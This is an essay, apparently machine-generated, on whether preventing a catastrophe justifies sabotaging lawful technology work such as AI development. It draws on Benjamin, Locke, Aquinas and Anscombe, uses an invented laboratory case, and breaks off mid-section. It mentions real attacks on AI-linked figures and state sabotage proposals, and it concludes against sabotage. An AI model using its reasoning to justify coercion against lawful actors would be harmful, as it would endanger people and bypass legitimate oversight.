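# Can a Good Safety Goal Justify Sabotage, or Only Legitimate Means?

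## What does it mean to ask whether a good end justifies sabotage?

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disabling property, equipment or work to stop or slow an activity. Workers have used it against employers, armies against enemy industry, and activists against businesses they thought destructive. People who commit sabotage for moral reasons usually defend it by citing the harm they wanted to prevent, while their critics usually object to the act itself. This disagreement is part of an old debate in ethics and law about whether ends justify means. It is hardest to settle when the activity is the lawful development of a technology that might kill a great many people.

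The question is whether a good aim, such as preventing a catastrophe, can justify damage, force or threats against people who are doing something lawful. If it cannot, which methods are legitimate, and why?

In a 1921 essay known in English as *Critique of Violence* (1996), the German philosopher and critic Walter Benjamin contrasted two views of how ends and means are justified. Under natural law, as he describes it, a just end justifies the means, so using force for a just cause raises no further difficulty. Under positive law, which is the law that human institutions have made, the means justify the end, so whatever people achieve by sanctioned steps counts as just. "Ends-first view" and "means-first view" are safer names for the two positions, because the natural-law tradition that descends from Thomas Aquinas forbids some means whatever the end.

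The question has practical relevance in 2026. Some writers on strategy have proposed that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Individuals have also carried out attacks. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) describes two in April: a shooting at the house of an American city councillor who had backed a data centre, and a petrol bomb that a man allegedly threw at the house of an AI company's chief executive. It also describes much peaceful opposition, and proposals in fourteen US states for moratoriums on data centres. The April attacks endangered people in their homes, so "sabotage" is the wrong word for them.

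### Sabotage, coercion and violence

Manson (2024), in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, points out that "sabotage" can mean either damaging property in a way that thwarts somebody's plan or thwarting a plan by any means, with or without damage. The definition above lies between these two senses. It covers an employee who disables a machine without breaking it, but not a colleague who talks the board out of buying the machine.

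The threshold for damage is partly a matter of convention. *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?* (Arridge, 2023) counts a thing as destroyed once it can no longer do what its makers intended. The British sabotage offence, in section 12 of the National Security Act 2023, sets a lower threshold for damage. It includes temporary damage and reduced reliability, and it covers information and electronic systems as well as physical things. But the offence also requires a purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, and a link to a foreign power. An employee who acted alone out of conscience would fall outside it, even if she had committed other crimes.

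Some definitions of sabotage include the motive. A set of lecture notes, *Activism*, gives the philosopher Michael Martin's account of ecosabotage, in which the person must aim to stop, frustrate or slow something she believes will harm the environment, act from religious or moral concern, break the law, and not act publicly. This account suits a study of activists but not of a state that disables another state's equipment, since the state may break none of its own laws and may have no moral concern. A definition that covers both should leave out motive, secrecy and law, which can be considered when arguing about whether the act was right.

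Coercion is the broader concept. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. One type, physical coercion, acts on the body, as when someone locks another person in a room. The other, volitional coercion, acts on the will, as when a robber threatens to kill you so that you hand over your money yourself.

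Sabotage fits neither type neatly. The employee who disables a machine doesn't touch the researchers or demand anything from them, but she prevents them from doing something they could otherwise have done. Older legal theory can count this as coercion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* shows. J. R. Lucas wrote in 1966 that people use force against a man when they prevent him, despite all his efforts, from doing what he wants and could otherwise have done. The jurist Hans Kelsen listed the destruction of property among the coercive acts of a state. "Coercive means" in this broad sense covers force, damage and threats that make others stop, whether or not anyone is injured.

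Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion is wrong by definition. On what Kiener calls moralised views, only an illegitimate threat is coercive, so an employer who tells a worker to do his job or lose it does not coerce him. On non-moralised views, a police officer who orders a man at gunpoint to drop his weapon coerces him, just as a robber coerces his victim, and which of them had the right to do so is a separate question. The non-moralised sense is the better one here, because in the moralised sense, calling sabotage coercive would already imply that it is illegitimate. The non-moralised sense also allows for the common view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that coercion is a *pro tanto* wrong (wrong unless something outweighs it) and that every society needs some of it.

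"Violence" has the least settled meaning of the three words. Benjamin's German title was *Zur Kritik der Gewalt*, as the critical edition *Toward the critique of violence* (2021) records, and *Gewalt* covers both violence and force, including the force of courts and police. English speakers tend to think first of injury to people, and disagree about whether smashing an object counts. Hart (1997), in *In Defence of Radical Direct Action*, wants to measure violence by the harm it inflicts and not by the use of physical force. By that measure, wrecking an empty machine would be less violent than many things that involve no force. Because people disagree so much about the word, it usually helps more to say who did what, to which thing or person, and who got hurt.

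### From persuasion to attacks on people

The ways people try to stop an activity form a rough scale. Persuasion comes first, since petitions, testimony and public argument leave the other side free to carry on. A strike goes further by withdrawing labour. In *Critique of Violence*, Benjamin argues that a strike, though it may seem a mere omission, becomes violent, as a form of extortion, when the strikers stand ready to return to the same work once the employer has met their terms. He also suggests that states conceded the right to strike because they feared something worse, since workers had earlier gone straight to sabotage and arson.

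Next comes the open blockade, where people physically block the way. It is generally illegal, but the blockaders show their faces, they need not damage anything, and the police can remove them. Secret damage to property comes after that, and attacks on people are at the far end. The loss from secret damage may outlast the protest, and the owners often have nobody to argue with or arrest. Whether action is open or secret matters to theories of protest. John Rawls, as Manson summarises him, sees civil disobedience as public, non-violent and conscientious, and expects those who practise it to submit to arrest as part of their appeal to the public's sense of justice. Saboteurs would often defeat their own purpose by announcing what they were doing.

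The scale ranks kinds of acts by how directly they override other people's choices, but it does not measure how bad a particular act is. A strike by doctors can lead to deaths, while wrecking an idle machine may cause none. Benjamin himself considered the doctors' strikes of his time a repellent use of violence.

Still, harm to property and harm to people should be judged separately. An owner can often replace a machine or accept compensation for it, but nobody can replace or compensate a dead person. Arguments that justify destroying objects may also fail to justify harming people. Manson starts from the idea that a victim may destroy an attacker's weapon in self-defence. Even if that reasoning extends to industrial equipment, it doesn't permit harming everyone who works with the equipment, and Manson warns that people have used the language of defence to rationalise murder.

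Merging the two also causes problems in the other direction. The US government classes sabotage by environmentalists as terrorism. In *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance?*, Vanderheiden argues against extending that word from attacks on noncombatants to attacks on inanimate objects. Manson adds the practical worry that if the state punishes damage to things as severely as violence against people, an activist who expects the heavier punishment either way may choose violence.

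Manson still treats damage to property as *pro tanto* wrong, and as doubly so when it is also illegal. The line between harming property and harming people can also be hard to draw in practice, because people depend on equipment and may be standing near it. A saboteur who puts people at risk is responsible for that risk as well as for the damage to the machine.

### Legality and legitimacy

Legality is conformity with the law in force, while legitimacy is the standing that entitles a person or an institution to use force or demand obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) illustrates authority with a teacher who sets homework and expects her say-so to give the pupils a reason to do it. Suppose a neighbour stops the same children in the street and sets them an exercise. He breaks no law, and his exercise may even be better than the teacher's, but he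 has no standing to set it.

Governments can be in the neighbour's position. A junta that seizes a capital may issue decrees, run courts and get most people to obey, and its decrees may well be the law in force. Philosophers call this effective or *de facto* authority. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as widely held, a legitimate authority actually has the right to rule, which the junta only claims. Sociologists often use "legitimacy" in Max Weber's sense, to mean people's belief that a regime has this right. Weber thought this belief could come from trust in the regime's legality, from tradition or from faith in the rulers. The first, moral sense is the relevant one for sabotage, because a whole population can be wrong about who has the right to rule it.

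Legitimacy differs from justice too. Rawls allowed that legitimate institutions may be unjust. Philip Pettit also allows the converse, that a state may impose a just social order in the wrong way and so be illegitimate. Similarly, a saboteur may be right about the danger and right that the work ought to stop, but still lack the standing to stop it by force.

The distinction also divides the means-first view. In one version, legitimacy depends only on whether the law authorizes the means, while in another it depends on whether the person using them has the standing to do so. The two can conflict, for instance when a government with no right to rule authorizes an act by law.

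### Justification and excuse

A justification makes a normally wrong act permissible, while an excuse is a reason not to blame someone for an act that was still wrong. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner illustrates the difference with answers people might give when asked why they hit a man. Someone who says "I had to protect myself" is offering a justification, because they are claiming that hitting him was the right thing to do. Someone who says "I finally lost my temper" is offering an excuse, because they are admitting that the blow was wrong and asking for understanding.

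J. L. Austin (1956) had a gentler example, in which someone drops a tea-tray. He has a justification if he did it because an emotional storm was about to break out in the room, and an excuse if he did it because there was a wasp.

It can be hard to tell whether someone acted rightly in an emergency or only understandably under pressure. Gardner imagines a fire engine driver who jumps a red light while hurrying to a blaze and causes a bad crash. He thinks different legal systems might judge the driver differently, and the same system might reach different judgments depending on details such as the driver's speed. People who commit sabotage in the name of safety tend to see their own situation as like the driver's.

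The answer may affect what other people have a right to do. Gardner mentions the argument that one may defend oneself against an assault that is merely excused, but not against a justified one. The same distinction would apply to an employee who disables a dangerous machine. If she is justified, a guard who knows all the facts may have no right to stop her by force, and a colleague may be free to help. If she is merely excused, because she panicked after weeks without sleep, we may decline to blame her, but the guard is certainly allowed to stop her and nobody should follow her example.

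Legal theorists mostly define justification and excuse in these moral terms. Berman (2003), in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, argues that this is a mistake about the criminal law. On his account, the legal distinction is only that a justified act is not a crime, while an excused defendant has committed a crime for which the court may not punish him. If Berman is right, a court could find an act of sabotage legally justified without deciding whether it was morally justified.

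### The Laboratory case

An invented example makes it possible to compare the different accounts. A laboratory is lawfully developing a new technology. Informed people give the technology a 10 per cent chance of killing very many. The regulator has declined to act. Four responses follow:

- (A) An employee secretly disables equipment.
- (B) A group openly blocks the entrance.
- (C) A foreign state disables the project.
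- (D) The national government closes the project by legal order.

We assume that nobody is injured in any of the four cases, so the verdicts concern only interference with work and property. All four have the same end, and all are coercive in the broad sense, including the government's order, which the police can enforce. The employee and the foreign state do much the same thing to the equipment, but the employee is a private person. The blockaders are also private, but differ from the employee in secrecy and in damage.

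If only the end mattered, the four acts would differ only in how well they worked and the harm and expense they caused. A test based only on legal authorization would justify the government's order but ordinarily not the acts of the employee or the blockaders, and its result for the foreign state's act would depend on whose law we applied.

The 10 per cent figure is meant to make the case hard. If "very many" meant a million people, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives, which is too many to ignore. But it also means there is a 90 per cent chance that the technology would not have caused the disaster, and then whoever stopped it would have wrecked lawful work without preventing one. The figure is also a judgement about something that has not happened before, and the informed people who made it might be wrong.

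The description leaves open how long each response would delay the work, whether another laboratory would take it over, and whether the employee had first tried to raise the alarm in other ways. Some accounts of ends and means depend on these facts, so their verdicts may change with them. Anyone who defends such an account has to say whether the act of the employee, the blockaders, the foreign state and the government is in each case justified, merely excused or neither, and which facts would change the answer.

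## How does Walter Benjamin set out the conflict between natural law and positive law?

Benjamin began *Critique of Violence* in December 1920, two years after the First World War ended. Sheehan recounts that the German authorities had crushed the revolution in 1919 and that a general strike had defeated a right-wing coup in March 1920. Benjamin mentions these events only in passing, but they help explain his examples, which include strikes, conscription, the police and parliaments. He says little about a lone person with a just cause. The essay is notoriously difficult, and its last third moves from law to Greek myth and the Hebrew Bible.

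### Ends, means and a circular argument

Benjamin starts by classifying violence as a means, and he thinks we can't fully judge it by asking whether its ends are just. A complete and certain list of just ends would tell us when to use violence if it were a moral kind of means, but not whether it is one. For example, someone may agree that the police are right to search for a kidnapped child and still doubt that torture is ever a moral way to find her. To settle such a doubt, Benjamin says, we need a criterion that distinguishes between means without considering the ends they serve.

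Natural law, as Benjamin presents it, has no criterion for judging means apart from their ends. Its supporters treat force as a raw material that is harmless unless somebody misuses it. Benjamin finds this view behind the Terror of the French Revolution and in Spinoza's theory of the state, which assumes that people had a right to use their force as they pleased before they gave it up to the state. Supporters of positive law instead treat violence as a product of history and ask whether a recognised authority sanctioned it.

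Benjamin's main claim is that both sides, despite their disagreement, share a "dogma" that people can attain just ends by justified means and can use justified means for just ends. Defenders of natural law argue from ends to means, and defenders of positive law argue from means to ends. Benjamin calls the argument circular because both inferences rely on the untested belief that just ends and justified means go together.

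In the Laboratory case, a defender of natural law, as Benjamin describes it, would say that the employee may disable the equipment because averting a catastrophe is just. A defender of positive law would say that closing the project is just because the government reached that decision lawfully, but would have to say the same of a lawful decision to subsidise the project.

To test the belief, we would need a criterion for ends that ignores means and a criterion for means that ignores ends. We might then find that just ends and justified means conflict. For example, it might be just to stop the laboratory even though every way of stopping it in time would be wrong. Benjamin says that the dispute would have no solution if there were such a conflict, and later in the essay he suggests that there may be.

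Benjamin then sets the question of just ends aside and starts provisionally from positive law, because its supporters at least distinguish between sanctioned and unsanctioned force before they look at particular cases. He doesn't accept their classification as a moral one, but he asks what we can learn about violence from the fact that people can draw such a line.

Benjamin describes natural law and positive law in broad terms. Axel Honneth, a German social philosopher, complains that Benjamin names no authors, though he does mention Spinoza. Whittington (2018), who quotes and answers Honneth's criticisms in *Walter Benjamin's Zur Kritik der Gewalt*, thinks the account is fair enough for its purpose. It is less fair to the followers of Aquinas, who rule out some means whatever the end and so already have a test of the kind that Benjamin finds missing.

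### Why states restrict private force

Benjamin calls an end "legal" if it has general historical acknowledgement and "natural" if not. For example, a man who wants his stolen bicycle back has to go through the police and the courts, and may not beat the thief to get it. Benjamin thinks European lawmakers of his day had set up legal routes like this wherever private force would have been useful. They limited the authority to punish even in education, which they otherwise left alone.

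The usual explanation for why states forbid private violence is that it would frustrate the purposes of the law. Benjamin replies that states would then object only to violence with illegal purposes, whereas they object to private violence whatever its purpose. He suggests that states want a monopoly of force to protect the law itself, and that private violence threatens the law merely by existing outside it. As evidence he points to the public's secret admiration for the "great" criminal, however repellent his aims.

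Suppose a statute requires laboratories to be safe and the regulator has failed to enforce it. An employee who disables the equipment may be serving the statute's purpose, but on Benjamin's account the state will still see her as a threat. A more ordinary explanation is that people who enforce their own judgements make mistakes and provoke retaliation, and a legal system may not survive much of this. Benjamin dismisses as "mere dogma" the claim that pursuing natural ends violently endangers legal ends. He doesn't show that the claim is false, and both it and his own explanation could be true.

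Benjamin's best case is the strike, because the state allows workers to use pressure that he counts as violent. The state understands the right to strike as a right to withdraw from the employer, while workers understand it as a right to use force for certain ends. These views conflict when workers in every industry strike at once. The workers appeal to their right. The government says they are abusing it, because the specific grievances lawmakers had in mind cannot exist in every workshop, and takes emergency measures. Benjamin concludes that governments fear strikes in a way they need not fear robbery, because strikers can change the law or found a new legal order, while a robber leaves the law as it was.

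War has the same power. Benjamin observes that even when nobody can challenge the victor, the parties need a peace ceremony, which turns the new situation into new law. He calls such violence lawmaking, and he calls violence law-preserving when a state uses it to enforce existing laws, as in conscription. He claims that all violence used as a means either makes law or preserves it. He also describes a cycle. The defenders of a legal order suppress its opponents, which slowly weakens the force that founded the order, until a new or formerly suppressed group wins and founds another.

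The police especially trouble Benjamin because they both make and preserve law. Whoever founds a legal order has to prove himself by winning, and whoever enforces one may not set himself new ends, but Benjamin thinks the police escape both restrictions. They step in "for security reasons" where the legal position is unclear, then claim legal force for their decisions. He considers this worse in democracies than under absolute monarchs.

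Honneth objects that Benjamin has generalised from the police abuses of his own time. Whittington answers with more recent abuses, including the "extraordinary rendition" of prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. Her examples show that such abuses also happen in democracies. But Benjamin's claim is about the police as an institution, and no list of abuses can show that policing has to be abusive.

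It is also unclear why force used for a lawful purpose could not stay within that purpose. Lichtenstein, in *Sovereignty, Genealogy, and the Critique of State Violence*, takes Benjamin's central claim to be that violence used as a means is illegitimate, whatever its ends and however lawful the procedure, because it turns into a way of reasserting power. He discusses two explanations for this. Christoph Menke thinks that law by its nature has to keep imposing itself on people who are outside it and cannot recognise it as legitimate. Daniel Loick replies that law can do without coercion, and cites the Jewish law of the diaspora, which had no state to enforce it.

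Lichtenstein agrees with Loick that sovereignty is the problem. He argues that states tolerate much ordinary lawbreaking but respond with force to what he calls "counter-law", a rival order with its own authority. An employee who disables one machine and makes no further claim may be only a lawbreaker, but a group that announces which technologies may exist and enforces its list by sabotage is setting up counter-law. Lichtenstein has some sympathy for counter-law when it serves emancipation. In Benjamin's terms, however, the group enforcing its list would be using lawmaking violence, as the founders of states do.

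### Talking, refusing and Sorel's two strikes

Benjamin next looks for ways to settle conflicts without violence, and rejects two that seem peaceful, contracts and parliamentary compromise. A contract gives each side the right to use force in some form if the other breaks it. Parliaments owe their existence to revolutions that their members have forgotten, and even a freely accepted compromise involves some compulsion, since each side gives way only because the other pressures it.

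But private people often reach nonviolent agreements through courtesy, sympathy and trust. Benjamin calls their methods "pure means". His model is the conference, and he takes it as a sign of its purity that legal systems originally did not punish lying. He thinks lawmakers later made fraud a crime because they feared that victims might turn violent.

Benjamin traces the right to strike to a similar fear, of the sabotage and arson that workers had used earlier. This is the essay's only mention of sabotage. It implies that such attacks helped workers win something, but Benjamin uses it to explain how governments acted and doesn't recommend the method.

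Diplomacy is the closest that states come to private agreement. Diplomats settle disputes case by case and without contracts, and Benjamin ranks their work above arbitration because it takes place outside every legal system.

For the class struggle, Benjamin turns to the general strike as the French syndicalist Georges Sorel described it. Sorel favoured the word "violence", which, according to Bock in *Gewalt und Recht*, he used for the force of the state's opponents, reserving "force" for the power that the state sanctions. Sorel distinguished between a political and a proletarian general strike. In the political strike, moderate socialists use the stoppage to gain control of a strong state, and the workers merely change masters. In the proletarian strike, the workers want to abolish the state. They have no programme, and will return only to work that is wholly transformed and that no state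 enforces. Benjamin calls the political strike violent and lawmaking, and the proletarian strike nonviolent and anarchistic.

Benjamin concedes that a proletarian general strike could be a catastrophe, because the modern economy may be less like a machine that stands idle without its stoker than like a beast that goes berserk when its tamer turns away. This doesn't change his verdict, because he holds that we can judge how violent an action is only by "the law of its means", not by its effects or ends.

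The principle has odd results. Suppose the researchers in the Laboratory case stop work. If they offer to come back once the managers accept an outside safety review, in Benjamin's terms they are practising extortion and their strike is violent. If they leave for good and refuse such work on any terms, they are breaking off relations, which he counts as a pure means, even if the review would have protected more people. Benjamin also doesn't keep to the principle himself. He ranks the doctors' strikes that repelled him as more immoral than the political general strike, and it is hard to see why unless he is counting an effect, the danger to patients.

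Sabotage is not a pure means on this account. Benjamin's examples are all of talking, agreeing or declining to work, and disabling a machine is none of these.

### Mythic and divine violence

Towards the end of the essay, Benjamin returns to the shared dogma. He asks what would follow if justified means conflicted irreconcilably with just ends, and if some violence were not a means at all. His everyday example is an outburst of anger, because an angry man may be violent without trying to achieve anything.

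Benjamin also denies that reason decides which means are justified or which ends are just. He says that violence imposed by fate decides the first and God decides the second. In his view, an end that is just in one situation is not just in another, however similar the two may be. If he is right, nobody could defend sabotage with a general rule such as "sabotage is permissible when it prevents a catastrophe", because a rule has to treat similar cases alike.

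Benjamin explains the rest of his argument through two stories. The first is the Greek legend of Niobe, who arrogantly challenges the gods. Apollo and Artemis kill her children and leave her alive, mute and guilty, as a boundary stone between gods and humans. She had broken no existing law, and Benjamin thinks the killing established one. He calls this mythic violence and identifies it with the lawmaking violence of states, which also draw boundaries and then hold people guilty for crossing them, even unknowingly.

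The other story is about Korah and his company, privileged Levites whom God destroys without warning or threat. Benjamin calls this divine violence. It destroys law instead of making it, expiates guilt, and kills without shedding blood. He sees a trace of it in education, which in its perfected form stands outside the law. He also believes people could one day break the cycle of legal violence and abolish state power. He calls revolutionary violence the highest form of pure violence by human beings.

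Benjamin adds that people can recognise only mythic violence with certainty, because the expiating power of divine violence is invisible to them. He allows an exception for "incomparable effects" but doesn't say what they would be. His argument might encourage a revolutionary, or a saboteur who felt called to prevent a catastrophe, but without such effects neither could be certain that their own violence was divine. He also thinks it is less urgent to decide whether pure violence has occurred in a particular case than to know that it is possible.

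The uncertainty matters in practice because Benjamin says divine violence may appear in a true war or in a crowd's judgement on a criminal. He gives no method for telling such a judgement from a lynching, a problem Wohlfarth raises in *Walter Benjamin and the Red Army Faction, Part 2*.

### "Thou shalt not kill"

Benjamin expects readers to object that his idea of divine violence lets people kill one another, and he denies that it does. He answers the question "May I kill?" with the commandment against killing.

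But the commandment comes before the deed, and he thinks nobody can derive a judgement of the deed from it. He therefore considers people mistaken when they condemn every killing because of the commandment. In his view it is a guideline for action, and persons or communities have to wrestle with it in solitude and, "in exceptional cases", take on themselves the responsibility of ignoring it. He says Judaism understood it this way when it refused to condemn killing in self-defence. The German word behind "exceptional" is *ungeheuer*, which Wohlfarth translates as "terrible", a much darker word.

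A person who ignores the guideline acts without permission, against a prohibition that still stands, and is responsible for doing so. She has no ordinary excuse either, because Benjamin says nothing about panic or lost tempers. He makes the same point in an aphorism from *One-Way Street*, quoted by Wohlfarth, that it can be ethical to kill a criminal but never to legitimise the killing.

The passage is about killing, and if people can take responsibility for ignoring even that commandment, perhaps they can also do so for ignoring a rule against damaging a machine. But the employee in the Laboratory case would still have to wrestle with that rule and make the decision without being able to cite the danger as authorisation.

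Soon afterwards, Benjamin discusses Kurt Hiller, a writer who had imagined an intelligent terrorist arguing that unless he kills, he will never bring about the worldwide rule of justice. Hiller answered that existence itself ranks higher than the happiness and justice of an existence. Benjamin calls this false and even ignoble if "existence" means merely being alive. But if it means the whole condition of being human, he sees a "mighty truth" in it, because he thinks it would be more terrible for humanity not to exist than for it not yet to be just.

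This claim only ranks two bad states of affairs, and Benjamin has argued from the start that a ranking of ends cannot settle what anyone may do to avoid the worse one. Out of context, it could be read as permission to prevent extinction by any means. But Benjamin is trying to save what is true in a reply to a terrorist, so it would be strange for him to justify terror here. The Laboratory case doesn't involve extinction anyway, unless "very many" means everybody.

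### Does the essay license terror?

For decades, readers have suspected that Benjamin's essay justifies political violence. Wohlfarth examines this suspicion through the Red Army Faction, a West German group that robbed banks, kidnapped people and carried out assassinations. He imagines which passages its members might have marked in red, such as Benjamin's criticisms of parliaments and the police, but doesn't claim that they were acting on his ideas.

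Wohlfarth defends Benjamin by citing the "Theologico-Political Fragment", a short text probably from the same period, in which Benjamin denies that theocracy has any political meaning. A revolutionary leader therefore cannot appoint himself God's deputy. Wohlfarth also stresses that Benjamin rejects every version of the claim that the end justifies the means. Yet he doesn't fully acquit the essay. He thinks the difference between Benjamin's pure violence and the group's violence is real and indispensable, but he questions whether anyone short of God could always recognise it.

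The most serious charge against Benjamin comes from Derrida (1992), in *Force of Law*. As Wohlfarth summarises him, Derrida considers Benjamin's sharp opposition between law and justice untenable, and sees a parallel between bloodless divine violence and the Nazi gas chambers. *Justice's Last Word* (2008) discusses the postscript, where Derrida takes up the "final solution" and finds Benjamin's essay too close to Martin Heidegger's philosophy.

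Wohlfarth answers that Derrida offers no evidence for the parallel. Benjamin himself explains "bloodless" in religious terms: blood is the symbol of mere life, and divine violence has power over life "for the sake of the living". This is a fair defence of what he meant but a weaker safeguard, because a murderer could also claim to act for the sake of the living, and by Benjamin's own account nobody could be certain whether the claim was true.

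Honneth worries about both the religion and the politics in Benjamin's argument. He reads Benjamin as wanting a politics free of all human purposes, and finds his attack on parliaments astonishingly close to the antidemocratic thought of the jurist Carl Schmitt. Whittington replies that Schmitt wanted a stronger sovereign, while Benjamin wanted a peaceable order. She also recalls that the socialist leaders Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht were murdered early in 1919, and that the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert was willing to tolerate the paramilitary *Freikorps*. At such a time, a person could distrust a parliamentary government without being antidemocratic.

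She thinks that Benjamin borrows methods of interpretation from religion but does not want to put God back in charge of history. Wohlfarth, in *Walter Benjamin and the Red Army Faction, Part 3*, is less willing to separate the critique from its religious inspiration.

Honneth is a hostile reader of Benjamin, but he makes one considerable concession. He thinks the passages on lawmaking violence show that a constitutional state of the European type cannot say unambiguously which violence is legitimate, because it always has to recognise new law created by force. This point does not depend on anything Benjamin says about God.

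Judith Butler and Simon Critchley treat the commandment as central to the essay. Whittington reports that Butler sees it as the starting point for a kind of responsibility that involves a continuing struggle with nonviolence, not as a coercive law. Butler admits that the destruction of Korah's company fits this reading badly.

In *Violence*, Bernstein describes both philosophers as deeply committed to nonviolence but unwilling to rule out violence in exceptional cases. Critchley even says that the guideline of nonviolence might itself "call for violence" against the violence of law, police and state. An article in *First Things* that shares Benjamin's title, *Critique of Violence*, points out the paradox that people would have to ignore the guideline to keep to it.

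Critchley's reading comes closest to a licence for violence, but it goes beyond what Benjamin wrote. Benjamin describes taking responsibility for ignoring a prohibition, which is different from obeying a call to violence. Bernstein observes that there are presumably no fixed criteria for an exception, and that the interpretation reveals as much about Butler and Critchley as about Benjamin.

Benjamin therefore does not permit terror, although the accusation that he does points to a weakness in his essay. He rejects the usual grounds for condemning a violent act, including its illegality, its results and the sanctity of life, and leaves the person who acts to struggle with the commandment against killing. The essay contains little else to restrain someone who finds that struggle easy.

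Benjamin rejects both the ends-first and the means-first view, so in the Laboratory case the employee cannot justify her sabotage by the catastrophe she hopes to avert, and the government cannot justify its closure order merely because it is lawful. Nothing he puts in their place permits sabotage. But he gives little help in choosing between the employee's act and the government's order, because he treats all legal violence as pernicious and hopes for the end of state power. Anyone who expects states to keep regulating laboratories needs to know which uses of legal force are better than others.

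## Does natural law really let a just end justify any means?

Benjamin objects that defenders of natural law judge force only by its ends. Some do, but "natural law" refers to two traditions, and he was criticizing the younger one.

The members of this natural law school wrote mostly in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and started from the rights individuals would have in a "state of nature", without any government. Spinoza, whom Benjamin names, argued in his *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670) that a thing's natural right extends as far as its power, so that big fish eat small ones by natural right. In his account, people surrender this right to the state in a social contract. Benjamin's other example is the Terror of the French Revolution, which Robespierre defended in 1794 as nothing but prompt, severe and inflexible justice. Benjamin also mentions popular Darwinism in *Critique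 of Violence*. He thinks its followers can easily move from believing that violence suits nature's ends to believing that it is therefore legal.

The label "ends-first" fits Robespierre better than Spinoza. Robespierre thought a virtuous end made terror just. Spinoza's individual needs no just end, because nothing he does can be called just or unjust before there is a state. Neither thinker treats force as needing its own justification.

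### Locke's right to enforce and to resist

John Locke belongs to the same modern tradition, but Benjamin's description fits him much less well. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the state of nature has a law that forbids people to harm one another in their life, health, liberty or possessions. Since there are no police, anyone may punish those who break it, even on behalf of a stranger, but only in proportion to the offence and only for reparation and restraint. Locke recognises that people are bad judges in their own cases, and this is a main reason they set up governments and give up their private power to punish.

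Locke holds that people living under a government keep a right to defend themselves when there is no time to call on the law. In his example, a traveller may kill a highway robber who draws a sword and demands his purse, even if it holds less than a shilling. But the traveller may not even hurt a man who refuses to return a hundred pounds he was asked to hold, although that man has done far more financial damage. This is because a court can make the second man repay the money, but it can't restore the traveller's life if the robber kills him. So even for Locke, the size of the loss doesn't settle whether the victim may use force.

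The danger in the Laboratory case resembles the robber's sword in that nobody could repair the harm afterwards. But Locke's robber uses force without right, while the researchers are doing lawful work and do not intend to kill anyone. There was also time to appeal to the regulator, who declined to act. On Locke's account, an employee who then disables the equipment is taking back a power she gave up when she accepted the protection of the law.

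Locke also defends a right of resistance. Rulers who use force against the people's rights, or betray the people's trust, put themselves in a state of war with the people, who may resist before the tyranny is complete. Locke expected people to use this right rarely. He thought they would put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and would rise only after a long series of abuses had revealed a design against them. He writes that "The people shall be judge" of whether this has happened, and warns that anyone who takes up arms will answer to God for it.

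A single refusal by a regulator looks like a mistake rather than a deliberate plan. If the laboratory had been bribing officials for years, the case would fit Locke's argument better, but even then the remedy would be to replace the officials. Locke's resisters fight a ruler, and nothing he says suggests that they may wreck a private business.

He does allow an innocent man's house to be pulled down in one kind of emergency, when this will stop a fire from spreading. But he offers this as an example of prerogative, the executive's discretion to act for the public good without a law or even against one. This example would support a government that closed the laboratory under doubtful legal powers more than it would support the employee.

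### Acts that no end can justify

The older tradition is natural-law ethics, which goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. His general test for a good act is in the part of the *Summa Theologica* that New Advent publishes as *Question 18. The good and evil of human acts, in general*. The object of the act (roughly, what the person does), its circumstances and its end must all be good. "Evil results from any single defect, but good from the complete cause," he writes, quoting an earlier author. One of his examples is stealing to give to the poor. The generous purpose doesn't make the theft good, just as a good deed like giving alms is spoiled when done out of vanity.

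The end still matters a good deal to Aquinas. He agrees with Aristotle that a man who steals in order to commit adultery is, strictly speaking, more an adulterer than a thief. By the same reasoning, an employee who disables equipment to save lives is more a rescuer than a vandal. But disabling the equipment has its own object, and if that object is wrongful, her purpose cannot make the whole act good.

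A lot therefore depends on how we describe the object. "Damaging another person's machine" sounds wrongful and "removing a danger" doesn't, though both describe her act. If "preventing a catastrophe" could count as the object, the test would be useless, because everyone with a good end would pass it. But circumstances can sometimes change what kind of act something is, and Aquinas relies on this when he discusses people in desperate need.

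The best-known rule of the tradition, from St Paul's letter to the Romans (3:8), is that nobody should do evil so that good may come. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 English edition), Aquinas uses it against people who would kill themselves for fear of consenting to a sin. He says the rule also applies when the aim is to avoid an evil, especially a small and uncertain one. The evil in the Laboratory case is enormous but uncertain. Aquinas's ban would hold even if the evil were both large and certain, and the uncertainty further weakens the argument for breaking it.

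The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe revived this way of thinking in her 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy". She accused English moral philosophers since Henry Sidgwick of leaving it open whether punishing an innocent person might sometimes be right. In her opinion, anyone who seriously thought this was an open question showed a corrupt mind.

*Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?* explains that she separated acts that are unjust in themselves, such as having a court execute someone innocent, from acts that are unjust only because of the circumstances. Her example of the second kind closely resembles sabotage. Normally you may not take and use a man's property without his permission, but you could use his machine to cause an explosion that destroys it if this would divert a flood or make a gap too wide for a fire to jump.

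So damaging a machine is not among the acts Anscombe rules out in advance. But she warned that a reasonable calculation of better consequences is not always enough to make such an act just, and she admitted that the boundary was complicated. In her examples, the flood and fire are already on their way, and nobody needs experts to confirm that they exist.

John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, offers a theory of why some acts are never permissible. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) he lists basic human goods, including life, knowledge and friendship, and argues that they have no common measure. If he is right, nobody can show that killing one person produces "more good overall", because these goods can't be added up, and it is always wrong to choose to destroy one of them. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), he, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that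 Western governments had to give up nuclear deterrence, even if the Soviet Union might then dominate them, because deterrence involved a conditional intention to kill civilians.

Property is not one of Finnis's basic goods, so a machine doesn't have the protection a researcher has. The prohibitions Benjamin overlooked mostly protect people.

### Double effect in the laboratory

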